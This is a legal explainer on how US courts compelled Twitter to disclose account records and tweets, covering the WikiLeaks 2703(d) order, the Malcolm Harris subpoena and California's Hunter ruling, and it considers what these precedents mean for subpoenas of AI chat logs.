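# Twitter Subpoenas as a Precedent for Compelled Disclosure of AI Chat Logs

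## What can a court make an online provider hand over?

Compelled disclosure is when a court or government agency makes a company hand over information it holds about its users. The main US statute covering online companies is the Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986. Since 2010, American courts have ordered Twitter (now X) to produce account records, posts and private messages. The best known order came from the criminal investigation of WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked government documents. Courts now face similar demands for chat logs, the stored conversations between users and AI models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the Twitter rulings are among the closest precedents.

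Investigators have sought or used chatbot conversations in cases of arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a paper by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. They do not always need the AI company's help. In the vandalism case, police say the suspect gave them the passcode to a phone, where they found the ChatGPT conversations. What an AI company must hand over depends on who is asking, which legal instrument they use, and what kind of information they want.

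### Subpoenas, 2703(d) orders and warrants

A subpoena is a demand for evidence. It is the easiest of the instruments to get because a lawyer can usually send one without first persuading a judge. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court criminal case about a defendant's bank records, the trial court's clerk had issued blank subpoenas and the prosecutor's office had filled them in. The issuer must still have legal authority to make the inquiry, the material must be relevant to it, and the demand must not be too vague or too broad. A recipient who objects can ask a judge to cancel ("quash") or narrow the subpoena.

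A judge can issue a 2703(d) order, named for a subsection of the SCA, only if the government offers "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to believe the information is relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. This standard is higher than the one for a subpoena but lower than probable cause. Congress set it in 1994, according to the amendment notes to *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* in the U.S. Code. Before then, the government only had to show reason to believe the information was relevant to a legitimate law enforcement inquiry. The provider can ask the court to quash or modify the order if the request is unusually voluminous or would impose an undue burden.

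A warrant requires probable cause, roughly a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A judge must approve it in advance, and it must specifically describe what officers may search for and seize. Unlike in a house search, no officer has to be present when police serve a warrant on an online provider. The company's staff normally find the files and send them. To the company, this can feel much like answering a subpoena, although the government had to show probable cause first.

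Prosecutors and police can use all three instruments. Criminal defendants and parties to civil lawsuits can use only the subpoena, because the SCA gives its powers to compel disclosure to a "governmental entity". The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* section limits that term to departments and agencies of the United States, a state, or a state's subdivisions, such as a city.

### What the Constitution leaves open

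The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures, but it fits online data badly. Kerr (2004) pointed out in *A User's Guide to the Stored Communications Act* that an internet user has no physical "home" on the network, only an account on somebody else's computers.

That matters because of the third-party doctrine, the rule that a person generally loses Fourth Amendment protection for information voluntarily given to a company or another person. In *Miller*, federal agents subpoenaed two Georgia banks, which turned over checks, deposit slips and statements without telling their customer. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the customer had no Fourth Amendment interest in these papers because they were the banks' own business records. It said a depositor "takes the risk, in revealing his affairs to another,"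 that the other will pass the information to the government, even if the depositor expected the bank to keep it in confidence. The Court applied the same doctrine three years later in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). At the request of police who had no warrant, a phone company had used a device called a pen register to record the numbers dialed from a robbery suspect's line. The Court reasoned that callers know they must give those numbers to the company, and so assume the risk that it will reveal them.

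Both opinions are narrower than the rule people often draw from them. In *Miller*, the justices stressed that checks are commercial instruments and "not confidential communications". In *Smith*, they stressed that a pen register does not pick up the contents of a call, and contrasted it with *Katz v. United States* (1967), where agents had listened in on a phone booth and the Court found a search. So the doctrine applies most firmly to records about how someone used a service, and is much less secure for what the person wrote or said there. The Court has also declined to extend it to every kind of record. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for a suspect's cellphone location history, which the government had obtained with a 2703(d) order.

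In 1986 nobody knew how far the doctrine would reach. A Senate committee warned that electronic data in the hands of a computer operator "may be subject to no constitutional privacy protection", according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress passed the SCA to provide some protection by statute.

### The vocabulary of the SCA

The statute gives more protection to what people communicate than to the records around it. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section defines contents to include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, so a private message counts as contents. Until 1986 the definition also covered the identity of the parties and the existence of the communication. Congress deleted those words, so the fact that one account wrote to another on a given day is no longer contents. Everything else about a subscriber is a non-content record: name,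 payment details, login times, and the IP addresses (network addresses) from which the person connected.

The SCA also distinguishes two types of provider. An electronic communication service (ECS) lets users send or receive electronic communications, as email and Twitter's direct messages do. A remote computing service (RCS) offers the public computer storage or processing, as a cloud backup service does. These were more clearly separate businesses when the law was written. Which label applies depends on what a company is doing with particular data, so one company can be an ECS for some of the data it holds and an RCS for the rest.

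Both labels come with conditions. For an ECS, the protection covers contents in "electronic storage", which means temporary storage on the way to delivery, or storage for backup. For an RCS, it covers contents that the provider holds solely to store or process them for the customer, and only if the provider has no authority to access them for other purposes. Many modern companies reserve that authority in their terms of service. The California Court of Appeal held in 2024 that Meta and Snap fall outside the statute for that reason, and the state's Supreme Court agreed that September to review the ruling. Whether an AI provider fits either definition is also in dispute. *The Stored Communications Act at 40* (Pervaiz, 2026) re-examines both definitions with AI services in mind.

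### What a provider may not volunteer

The SCA's two central sections are 2702 and 2703. Section 2702 restricts what providers may disclose on their own initiative. A provider that serves the public may not knowingly divulge the contents of its users' communications unless an exception applies. It may disclose them to the addressee, with the consent of the sender or a recipient, or where necessary to run the service or protect its own rights or property. Other exceptions cover reports of child exploitation, emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, evidence of crime that the provider came across inadvertently, and certain orders from foreign governments. The provider may also disclose contents when the government uses the compulsory powers in section 2703.

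By contrast, the SCA lets a provider give non-content records to "any person other than a governmental entity". The provider may not volunteer them to the government, outside a similar list of exceptions. Under the SCA alone, a private investigator could receive a user's login history that a police officer would need legal process to get. Other privacy laws or the company's own promises may still prevent the disclosure.

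### What the government can compel

Under Section 2703, the legal instrument required depends on the kind of data. The following table gives the least demanding route the statute's text allows for each kind.

| What the government wants | Minimum instrument | Must it tell the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic subscriber records: name, address, session times, length of service, network address, means of payment | Subpoena | No |
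| Other non-content records | 2703(d) order | No |
| Contents in an ECS's electronic storage for 180 days or less | Warrant | No |
| Contents in an ECS's electronic storage for more than 180 days, or covered contents held by an RCS | Subpoena or 2703(d) order | Yes, in advance, though the government can often delay this; with a warrant, no |

The government can also require a provider to preserve the data it already has while the government prepares a legal demand for it. This needs no court's approval and lasts 90 days, plus another 90 if the government renews the request. A provider that discloses data in accordance with an order, warrant or subpoena under the SCA is immune from lawsuits over the disclosure. Complying therefore carries little risk of being sued by users, while fighting the demand costs money.

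The 180-day line is the oddest part of the scheme, because a message loses protection with age without becoming any less private. If a user receives a private message on March 1 and the provider keeps it in electronic storage, prosecutors need a warrant to get it in early August. By October 1 the message is 214 days old, and under the statute's text alone a subpoena with notice to the user would be enough. The rule comes from an era when providers stored little. They now "routinely store everything", according to scholars quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022). The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* describes bills from 2015 that would have required a warrant for email of any age, but the rule is still in the Code.

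In practice, the age of the contents now matters little, because major providers ask the government for a warrant before they release any contents, old or new. The likely reason is *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the contents of their email and that the government needs a warrant to take them from a provider. That court's rulings bind only the federal courts of Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but a national company gains little from running one procedure for users in Ohio and a looser one for users in Texas. The warrant rule for older contents therefore rests on one appeals court's reading of the Constitution and on company policy, which is a less secure basis than a statute.

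### When someone other than the government asks

Section 2702 has no exception for civil subpoenas. A spouse in a divorce or a company in a contract dispute can subpoena a covered provider for non-content records, but the provider must refuse to turn over private messages unless one of the listed exceptions applies. The statute restricts only the provider, so litigants usually get around it by demanding the messages from the account holder, who has access to them and whom the court can order to produce them.

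The ban on disclosure has no exception for criminal defendants either. Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a legal publisher's summary of a 2018 California Supreme Court ruling, describes two defendants who subpoenaed Facebook, Instagram and Twitter for the communications of a homicide victim and a prosecution witness. The court held that the subpoenas were unenforceable for messages to specific people and for posts that the user had kept restricted, according to Justia's *California Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*. But it treated making a post public as consent to disclosure, and held that the companies must produce posts that the user had made public and left public if state law authorized the subpoena. The duty to produce them came from the subpoena, since the consent exception only lifts the ban on disclosure.

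In all these examples, the provider is not a party to the dispute. When the provider is the defendant, the other side does not need a subpoena because it can use discovery, the exchange of evidence that court rules require of the parties before trial. In federal court, the material must be relevant to a claim or defense and proportionate to the needs of the case, and a party that disobeys a discovery order risks penalties that can include losing the lawsuit. News publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement have sought ChatGPT conversations this way. The people who had those conversations are not parties to the lawsuit, and most have no connection to the dispute. Section 2702 has no special rule for a covered provider that is being sued; its ban on divulging contents applies to disclosures to "any person or entity". The exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property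 might help a company that wants to use the messages in its defense, but it fits poorly when the company is trying to keep them out of the case.

### What Twitter and an AI provider store

Twitter and AI companies hold similar account records, but the conversations they store are different. When federal prosecutors obtained a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data in 2025, they asked OpenAI for names, account credentials, session histories and IP addresses, all of which they could also have requested from Twitter.

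| | Twitter | An AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Account records | Name or handle, email address, login times, IP addresses | Much the same, with payment details for paying users |
| Posts or prompts | Posted content, which the user wrote and published to others | Prompts: what the user types, says or uploads to the model, usually with no other person as the audience |
| Private messages | Direct messages between users | Few or none, apart from shared or group chats |
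| Model outputs | None in the years of the early rulings | The model's replies, stored beside the prompts |
| Inferred data (what the provider's systems or staff conclude about a user) | Mainly guesses about interests, for advertising | Memory summaries, estimated ages, safety flags |

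## What did the WikiLeaks order to Twitter decide?

The WikiLeaks order was a 2703(d) order for account records. People often mistakenly describe it as a subpoena for tweets or private messages, but the government asked for neither. Two judges in Virginia upheld the order in 2011. An appeals court took up the case in 2013 but ruled only on secrecy.

### The order and its text

Magistrate Judge Theresa Buchanan, who handled preliminary criminal matters at the federal district court for the Eastern District of Virginia, signed the order on December 14, 2010. She heard only from the government, which was investigating the release of classified documents to WikiLeaks and the alleged role of Chelsea Manning, then a US Army private. Buchanan sealed the order and the government's application, and she forbade Twitter to tell anyone about them.

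District Judge O'Grady, who later reviewed Buchanan's rulings, wrote in *In re Application of the United States of America for an Order* (2011) that Twitter asked the court to lift the secrecy and the government consented. Buchanan unsealed the order on January 5, 2011, and allowed Twitter to tell the users. The application, which set out the facts justifying the order, stayed sealed.

The order covered every account "registered to or associated with" eight names. They were WikiLeaks, its founder Julian Assange, Manning (as Bradley Manning), the usernames rop_g, ioerror and birgittaj, and two of the people behind those usernames, Rop Gonggrijp and Birgitta Jónsdóttir. It ran from November 1, 2009 "to present", a little over 13 months. Part A demanded account information:

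- names, usernames and other identities
- postal and email addresses and other contact details
- connection records, or the times and lengths of sessions
- start date, length of service and types of service used
- telephone or other subscriber numbers, including temporarily assigned network addresses
- means and source of payment, including card or bank account numbers, and billing records

Part B demanded "all records and other information" relating to the same accounts and period, including:

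- activity records for each connection, with its date, time, length and method, the volume of data transferred, the username, and the source and destination IP addresses
- non-content information associated with any stored communication or file, such as source and destination email and IP addresses
- correspondence and notes of records related to the accounts

Part A closely follows the SCA's list of basic subscriber records, so prosecutors could have obtained most of it with a subpoena, but they needed a 2703(d) order for the rest. Buchanan issued the order under the part of section 2703 that covers only non-content records, and neither side disputed that it sought only those records, although the phrase "all records and other information" sounds broad enough to include tweets and direct messages.

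The demand for information "associated with" communications, such as who had written to whom, may explain some of the confusion. Even the appeals court described this demand loosely. *In Re* (Gregory, 2013) listed "direct messages to and from email addresses and Internet Protocol addresses" among the data, although the order never mentions direct messages. The opinion also recorded that the government later dropped its request for financial information.

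### The challenge

Three of the users challenged the order in court on January 26, 2011. Jacob Appelbaum (ioerror) was an American computer security researcher, Gonggrijp was a Dutch one, and Jónsdóttir was a member of Iceland's parliament. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, represented Jónsdóttir, according to the ACLU's case page, *Twitter Wikileaks Court Order*. The three users asked Buchanan to vacate (cancel) the order, unseal the application, and reveal any similar orders to other companies. Assange and Manning did not take part.

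On March 11, 2011, Buchanan refused to vacate the order and gave her reasons in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *In Re* (2011). The users took their objections to District Judge Liam O'Grady, who upheld her decision on November 10, though several of his reasons differed from hers. His opinion also circulates as *In re United States*. He reviewed her decision deferentially but added in a footnote that it would also survive a fresh review.

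### Could the users object at all?

Buchanan held that the users had no standing, the legal right to bring a claim, under the SCA. She reasoned that section 2704 lets a customer contest an order for the contents of communications, and this order was only for records.

O'Grady noted that neither side had adopted this analysis, and he wrote his own. He read section 2704 more narrowly, as applying only when an order requires the provider to make a backup copy of the contents. Because Congress let users object in advance in that situation, he inferred that it had deliberately withheld the chance in all others. The SCA also limits the remedies for "nonconstitutional violations" to those it lists, such as damages or discipline for officials, which come after the disclosure.

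That left the users' constitutional claims. O'Grady held that they could not bring a Fourth Amendment challenge without a reasonable expectation of privacy in the data, so in practice they had to win their main argument to establish that they were entitled to make it. He and Buchanan both considered the merits anyway, and so ruled on questions they might have avoided.

### Did the order ask for too much?

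The users had to challenge an application they had never seen. They argued that most of their public tweets had nothing to do with WikiLeaks, so more than a year of their account records must include a lot of irrelevant data. Buchanan remained satisfied that the government had offered specific facts. She wrote that the order's scope was appropriate "even if it compels disclosure of some unhelpful information", because investigators routinely use 2703(d) orders to get records, only some of which turn out to be essential.

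O'Grady read the sealed application and agreed. He gave four reasons why the order was not too broad:

1. Disclosing these records affected no constitutional right, so the government did not have to tailor its request narrowly.
2. The statute requires reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant. It does not require proof that they are, as a trial would.
3. Investigators need some surrounding material to understand the facts that matter.
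4. An investigation exists to find out whether a crime has occurred, so confining it to one theory at the start would defeat its purpose.

The last three would apply to almost any demand, including one for private messages, but the first would not, because it depends on O'Grady's Fourth Amendment ruling later in the same opinion.

As a fallback, the users relied on a 2010 ruling by the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, that a magistrate judge may sometimes require probable cause before issuing a 2703(d) order. Buchanan declined to require it, saying that a higher standard at an early stage would "needlessly hamper an investigation". O'Grady went further and held that she had no discretion to require it.

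O'Grady and the Third Circuit disagreed about how to read one sentence of the statute. It provides that an order "may be issued by any court" with jurisdiction and "shall issue only if" the government meets the factual standard. The Third Circuit took "may" to give judges discretion. O'Grady thought it merely identified which courts can issue an order. On his reading, a judge must issue the order once the government meets the standard, and could refuse a troubling but factually adequate demand only on constitutional grounds.

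### The First Amendment claim

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and, by implication, the freedom to associate with others. In the civil rights era, the Supreme Court relied on that freedom to stop Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's membership list. The users argued that Twitter's records would similarly let the government draw a "map of association", which would make people more cautious about speaking or following others.

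Buchanan rejected this mainly because the users had "already made their Twitter posts and associations publicly available". She could not see how disclosing non-content records would discourage them further. She also found that the government had a legitimate interest in the records and saw no sign of bad faith. Under the Fourth Circuit's precedents, she had to balance these interests case by case, without placing a special burden on the government.

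O'Grady attributed the point about publicness to the government and gave mostly different reasons of his own. The order did not ask for a membership list, and the users had offered no evidence of harassment or intimidation. He added that they had disclosed a possible link to WikiLeaks by challenging the order publicly. Since they had not shown any harm to their freedom of association, he did not need to decide which legal test applied.

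Neither answer fully meets the objection. Login times, IP addresses and the existence of private messages are not public, though a user's tweets and list of followed accounts may be. The point about the lawsuit is weaker still, because anyone who openly contests such an order discloses the same link. The court might have ruled differently on the claim if there had been evidence that disclosure had deterred people or exposed unknown associates.

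### The Fourth Amendment and IP addresses

The users based their Fourth Amendment claim on their IP addresses and did not ask the court to rule separately on records of who had written to whom. They argued that a series of IP addresses could reveal their movements and where they were, including inside private homes. Buchanan answered that she knew of no authority finding that an IP address shows location precisely, "let alone provides insight into a home's interior".

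O'Grady examined the users' comparison with *United States v. Karo* (1984), in which agents hid a radio beeper in a can of ether and used it to learn that the can was inside a particular house. The Supreme Court held that this required a warrant. O'Grady saw two differences. The ether had been out of public view, but the users had sent their IP addresses out of their homes and across the internet. Twitter had also made the records in running its business, while the agents in *Karo* had done the tracking themselves. He thought that any precise location would come from combining IP addresses with other information.

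Both judges also relied on the third-party doctrine. Buchanan compared an IP address to the dialed phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland*. The users replied that callers know what number they are dialing, but most people don't notice their browser sending an IP address. O'Grady answered that data travels over the internet in packets, each stamped with the addresses of its sender and recipient, and that a website needs the visitor's address to reply. In his view, someone who chooses to use the internet therefore accepts that disclosure, whether or not they ever see the address.

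Under this reasoning, disclosure is voluntary only in the sense that people choose whether to go online. The same Third Circuit opinion had said that cellphone customers do not voluntarily share their location history with the phone company in any meaningful way. O'Grady distinguished that opinion partly because nothing showed that a phone had to disclose its location to complete a call, while an IP address is a "functional necessity" of internet communication.

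*Carpenter*, the Supreme Court's later ruling on cellphone location history, weakens part of the judge's reasoning. Under that ruling, a record can be protected even if a private company made it for its own purposes. The argument from necessity holds up better for IP addresses, which have a narrower function and usually reveal location less precisely.

O'Grady set aside *Warshak*, the 2010 email ruling, because it concerned contents and the Twitter order sought only records. He drew on a Ninth Circuit decision that found a "clear line" in *Smith* between unprotected addressing information and protected content. He also ruled that even if the users had some expectation of privacy in their IP addresses, the order was reasonable, partly because it was limited in time and sought no content.

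### What did the click prove?

To open a Twitter account, each user had to click a button below a small text box of terms, which included agreement to Twitter's privacy policy. The policy listed the information Twitter collected, including IP addresses, location, search terms and pages visited. Under the policy, Twitter could disclose account information if it believed this was reasonably necessary to comply with a legal request.

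At the hearing on February 15, 2011, Buchanan asked the users' lawyer, John Keker, whether his clients had agreed to the policy. Keker would not accept that they had. He said he had never read such terms in full himself and complained that the policy "was jammed down their throat". He conceded that users had to agree to it to have an account, but called this only one factor in deciding what privacy a user could reasonably expect.

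In a footnote, Buchanan held that the users had agreed "to turn over to Twitter their IP addresses and more", whether or not they had read or understood the policy. She treated their click as a contract, citing earlier rulings that enforce "clickwrap" agreements, in which people accept terms by clicking a button.

O'Grady was more careful. He said that whether the policy bound the users by contract was "an issue not presented", and that the policy's lack of prominence was "not irrelevant". He treated the click as evidence that the users were willing to give Twitter the information, to be weighed with everything else. The other evidence was strong, since the internet cannot work without IP addresses and O'Grady thought it improbable that two computer security experts were unaware that websites might log them.

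The two approaches would lead to different results in a case about something more sensitive. If the click is a contract, a company can enlarge what its users have given up by rewriting its policy, but a court that treats the click only as evidence can still ask what an ordinary user would reasonably expect. O'Grady's approach fits better with *Smith*, which he quoted elsewhere in the opinion. In that case, the Supreme Court declined to let Fourth Amendment protection vary with the "billing practices of a private corporation", and a rule that follows each company's terms of service would make it vary in much the same way.

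Both judges were also ruling on a modest disclosure. Twitter's policy said plainly that the company collected IP addresses, and the government wanted those addresses. Neither judge had to decide whether users who accepted similar terms would give up their privacy in direct messages.

### Due process and Iceland

The users also claimed a due process right to be heard before Twitter complied. Buchanan briefly dismissed the claim because they had cited no authority for it. O'Grady discussed it for several pages, applying the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case on disability benefits. The test weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest.

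He found the private interest limited because a judge had already reviewed the application and users could raise their objections later if the government prosecuted them. On the government's side, he worried that people who learned of an order in advance would destroy electronic evidence, and that routine challenges would expose grand jury investigations. He wrote that a general rule of notice to everyone whose records the government sought would be "catastrophic".

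This answer helps a user who ends up on trial much more than one whose records the government takes but who is never charged. O'Grady did not think such a person had lost much, since the order affected none of their "life, liberty, or property". That view would be harder to defend for private conversations than for connection logs.

Jónsdóttir also made an argument based on comity, the respect that courts give to another country's laws and official acts. Icelandic law gives members of parliament strong immunity, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organization of national parliaments, filed a brief on the issue. Buchanan found no conflict between the two countries' laws. The immunity protects members from having to answer for their opinions and votes, and the order did not make Jónsdóttir do so. Nobody had shown that the immunity covered public tweets. The order also required nothing of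 Jónsdóttir, because it was addressed to an American company.

Buchanan added that Jónsdóttir had assumed the risk of a US government request by consenting to Twitter's privacy policy. In a footnote, she expressed "serious doubts" that either Jónsdóttir or Gonggrijp, as foreigners living abroad, had rights under the US Constitution. The users did not object to the comity ruling, so O'Grady left it in place, and he did not need to decide whether the Constitution protected Jónsdóttir. Both points therefore rest only on a magistrate judge's reasoning.

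### What the appeals court decided

On January 4, 2012, O'Grady denied the users' request to suspend his ruling while they appealed. Their appeal, filed on January 20, concerned the secrecy of any orders to other companies and the court's system for listing such cases. According to the ACLU, it did not contest his refusal to vacate the Twitter order. Gregory listed the validity of that order among the issues the users had abandoned.

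The Fourth Circuit rejected the appeal on January 25, 2013. It treated the case as a request for mandamus, an extraordinary remedy for which the users had to show a "clear and indisputable right" to what they wanted. The court held that the First Amendment gives the public no right to see 2703(d) orders during an investigation, because these proceedings have no history of openness and publicity would frustrate them.

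The users did gain one principle when Gregory held that 2703(d) orders are judicial records, which the common law presumes the public may see. But the government can overcome that presumption with a stronger interest in secrecy, and here Buchanan had properly found that disclosure could reveal targets and witnesses. The users could ask again once the government's need for secrecy had faded. Judge Samuel Wilson agreed with the result but objected to the presumption. He thought it strange that a statute meant to protect subscribers' privacy should give the public a claim to see orders about them.

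### How far the rulings reach

Some of the holdings would look different if the government had wanted messages, or if the users had kept their posts private.

| Holding | Does it depend on the posts being public? | Does it depend on the data being records? |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot use the SCA to challenge the order in advance | No | Yes for Buchanan. For O'Grady, even an order for contents is open to challenge only if it requires a backup copy |
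| The order was not too broad | No | Partly, because O'Grady relied on the absence of any constitutional right in the data |
| No First Amendment violation | Yes for Buchanan, much less for O'Grady | Partly, because Buchanan stressed that the order sought no content |
| No Fourth Amendment interest in IP addresses | No | Yes |
| No due process right to a hearing first | No | Partly, because O'Grady thought the privacy interest limited |
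| Comity does not protect Jónsdóttir | Partly, because Buchanan doubted that immunity covers public tweets | Partly, because the order sought nothing about parliamentary acts |

The most important factor in the decision was that the government requested records but not messages. Whether the information was public mattered less than the popular account of the case suggests. The users lost on their IP addresses even though nobody had posted them.

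The decision to uphold the order is fairly weak precedent. A federal district judge's opinion can persuade other courts but does not bind them. O'Grady noted that neither the Supreme Court nor the Fourth Circuit had clearly settled how the Fourth Amendment treats IP addresses. His view of judges' discretion also conflicts with the Third Circuit's. The Fourth Circuit's 2013 decision does bind federal trial courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, but only on access to the court's files.

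Lawyers still cite O'Grady's opinion, most often for the narrower point about standing. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed that August in a Fourth Circuit appeal over another 2703(d) order from the same district court, cites it to show that courts have left users without a statutory right to contest such orders. The ACLU argues that providers must therefore be able to raise their users' privacy interests.

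The ACLU does not concede that O'Grady was also right to limit constitutional challenges. It also quotes *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), in which the Supreme Court described Google location history as information "that a user reasonably understands as his own". In the new appeal, the Fourth Circuit could decide what the Constitution requires of a 2703(d) order, a question the WikiLeaks users dropped before it reached that court.

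## When have courts compelled the posts themselves?

The WikiLeaks order covered only records, so it did not test whether a court would make Twitter hand over tweets. The best-known ruling on that question came the following year, in the prosecution of a New York protester for disorderly conduct.

### The Brooklyn Bridge tweets

On October 1, 2011, New York police arrested more than 700 people during an Occupy Wall Street march on the Brooklyn Bridge. Prosecutors charged one of them, the writer and editor Malcolm Harris, with disorderly conduct for marching on the roadway. They expected Harris to argue that the police had led or escorted the marchers there, and they believed his tweets would contradict that claim.

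On January 26, 2012, the Manhattan District Attorney's office subpoenaed Twitter for all user information for Harris's account @destructuremal, including the email address, and "any and all tweets posted" from September 15 to December 31, 2011, as quoted in Twitter's later motion to quash. A second subpoena followed on March 8 for another of Harris's accounts, according to Twitter's *Brief for Non-Party Movant-Appellant* (2012).

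Prosecutors needed the company's help even though the tweets had been public. People could no longer reach the old tweets on the site because newer ones had crowded them out, according to the Associated Press' *NY protester with subpoenaed tweets pleads guilty*. The account information could also help show that the account was Harris's.

On April 20, Judge Matthew Sciarrino refused to quash the January subpoena in *The People of the State of New York v. Malcolm Harris*. He held that Harris had no standing to object, but still reviewed the demand under the SCA. He found the subpoena sufficient for basic account details. For the tweets, he treated his ruling as a 2703(d) order and found that prosecutors had offered the specific facts such an order requires. They had described the defense they expected and pointed to published statements by Harris that seemed to contradict it and to link him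 to the account. Sciarrino told Twitter to deliver everything to him first so that he could pass on only the relevant parts.

He compared tweets to the bank records in *Miller* because users send their words to Twitter, whose terms allow it to distribute them to anyone. He also relied on the size of the audience. Harris's tweets were "by definition public", and Harris knew that Twitter would instantly show them to anyone with internet access.

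### Shouting from a window

Twitter then asked Sciarrino to quash his own order. On June 30, in a second opinion with the same title, he ruled against the company on almost everything and gave much more weight to the tweets' audience.

Sciarrino imagined a man who opens his window and screams down to a young woman that he is sorry he hit her and wants her to come back upstairs. Prosecutors could make a passerby who heard him from across the street testify at trial about what he yelled. Sciarrino thought the internet was now the street, and companies such as Twitter and Facebook could be the witnesses. In his view, a person who posts a tweet has no more reasonable expectation of privacy in it than the man has in his apology. He wrote that "the act of tweeting or disseminating communications to the public" controls.

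The comparison works well for Harris but less well for Twitter. A passerby hears a shout by chance, while Twitter received every tweet because it ran the service. This difference hardly matters for public tweets, which anyone could have read, but it would matter a great deal for something that only the company had received.

Sciarrino wrote that a private email, a direct message or "a private chat" would require a warrant based on probable cause, and he distinguished *Warshak* because it concerned private email. Prosecutors had not asked for private messages, so his remark about them was not part of the holding.

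### Why the last day's tweets needed a warrant

Sciarrino upheld the demand for tweets from September 15 to December 30 but required a warrant for those from December 31. The distinction depended on the tweets' age, not their content. The SCA requires a warrant for communications stored for 180 days or less, and by his count only the last day's tweets were that recent. His count was slightly off, because a tweet from December 31 was 182 days old on the day he ruled.

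The result depends heavily on the date used to measure the tweets' age. On the date of the subpoena, the oldest tweet was 133 days old, so the same rule would have required a warrant for all of them. By April 20, any tweets from the day of the march were 202 days old and had lost that protection, only because three months had passed while Harris and the prosecutors argued.

The warrant requirement also fits badly with the rest of the opinion. Sciarrino wrote that the SCA protects only private communications. If that were right, prosecutors would not need a warrant for a public tweet of any age.

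Twitter resisted until September 14, when it gave Sciarrino the printed tweets in a sealed envelope. It faced steep fines and contempt charges if it refused, according to PRI (2012). Harris pleaded guilty in December and received six days of community service. The Associated Press reported that a prosecutor read some of the tweets in court, including "The police didn't lead us onto the bridge. They were backing up".

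The New York Supreme Court, Appellate Term, dismissed Twitter's appeal as academic in *People v Harris (Malcolm)* (2013), without deciding its merits, because the company had already surrendered the records. The same court, which is not the state's highest despite its name, affirmed Harris's conviction in 2014. Sciarrino's opinions are thus the work of one city criminal court judge, and other courts are free to disagree with them.

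### When is a post public?

Harris's account was open to everyone, so Sciarrino did not have to decide what happens when a user restricts the audience. A federal judge in California had considered that question two years earlier. The artist Buckley Crispin had sued the clothing designer Christian Audigier over the use of his artwork. Audigier's side subpoenaed Facebook, MySpace and the web host Media Temple for Crispin's communications. A magistrate judge let the subpoenas stand, partly because he thought the sites' messaging services were only for public display.

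District Judge Margaret Morrow disagreed in *Crispin v. Christian Audigier, Inc.* (2010). She quashed the subpoenas for email and private messages, which she called "inherently private". Facebook wall posts and MySpace comments were harder to decide because the only evidence about who could see them was a Wikipedia article. She sent that question back so that the magistrate judge could look at Crispin's privacy settings. Morrow did not order any company to produce posts, though people sometimes cite the case as if she had.

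She also held that the size of a restricted audience has "no legal significance". Otherwise, she reasoned, a law firm could lose the statute's protection because thousands of employees had access to its stored documents. Sciarrino thought Harris's best argument was that a tweet resembles an email copied to hundreds of people, but did not think it helped him. Under Morrow's approach, however, an email to hundreds of chosen people is still private.

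The California Supreme Court took up both issues in *Facebook, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2018), which lawyers usually call *Hunter*. The defendants, Derrick Hunter and Lee Sullivan, were awaiting trial for murder after a drive-by shooting in San Francisco. They wanted posts and messages by the victim and by Renesha Lee, the only witness who placed Sullivan at the killing. Renesha Lee had at least one public Twitter account, and the defense had already copied threatening tweets from it. But the lawyers also wanted anything she had deleted, and they needed to persuade a jury that the tweets were hers.

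In the lower courts, both sides had assumed that the SCA barred the companies from disclosing even public posts. The justices doubted this and asked for new briefs, and the companies then conceded that the assumption was wrong. The court relied on a 1986 House Judiciary Committee report that discussed electronic bulletin boards. The committee thought that people who post on one "should be considered to have given consent" to disclosure if they have good reason to know that the public can freely read the board.

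This gave *Hunter* a different legal basis from the two earlier cases. Morrow and Sciarrino had both written as if the SCA does not protect public posts. The California court thought Morrow's result was right but the reasoning was wrong. It held that section 2702 initially bars providers from disclosing both public and private posts, and that the consent exception then lifts the ban for public ones.

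The companies also argued that the exception left the choice to them because it says they "may" disclose. The court disagreed, reading "may" only as lifting the ban on disclosure. In 2020, the same court confirmed that Facebook could not use the SCA to resist a subpoena for posts that had been public and remained so.

The defendants argued for a broader rule, under which a post to a large group of friends is public in practice because any of them can copy it and pass it on. Google replied in a supporting brief that a single recipient can do that too, so by this logic no message would be private. The court agreed with Google and held that a restricted post remains restricted however many friends can see it. It declined to decide whether that would hold for a post shared with all but one or two of Facebook's roughly two billion users.

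The court also left open whether a user who deletes a public post, or restricts it later, withdraws consent, as the companies claimed. The defendants called that argument an attempt to "un-ring" a bell, since search engines and other people may already have copies. Nobody had established which posts were public or what had happened to them since, so the court returned the case to the trial judge without ordering the companies to produce any particular post.

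The California court described section 2703 as governing the government's demands for public as well as private communications. If Sciarrino was right about the 180 days, a prosecutor would need a warrant to get yesterday's public tweet from Twitter, while a defendant in California could get it with a subpoena. This oddity rarely causes trouble in practice, because a prosecutor can usually read the tweet and save a copy.

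These judges used different legal theories, but all of them gave great weight to how widely the author had shared the material. They were willing to let a litigant get posts from a company if the author had made them public, but were much more protective of messages and posts sent to chosen people. *Hunter* is the only one of these decisions that binds other courts, and it binds only California courts.

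### An ordinary chat has no audience

The case for treating a chat log like a tweet is weak under this rule. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a divorce has not, in the terms of *Hunter*, set the conversation to be public, and a company could not infer consent to disclosure just because the user typed it.

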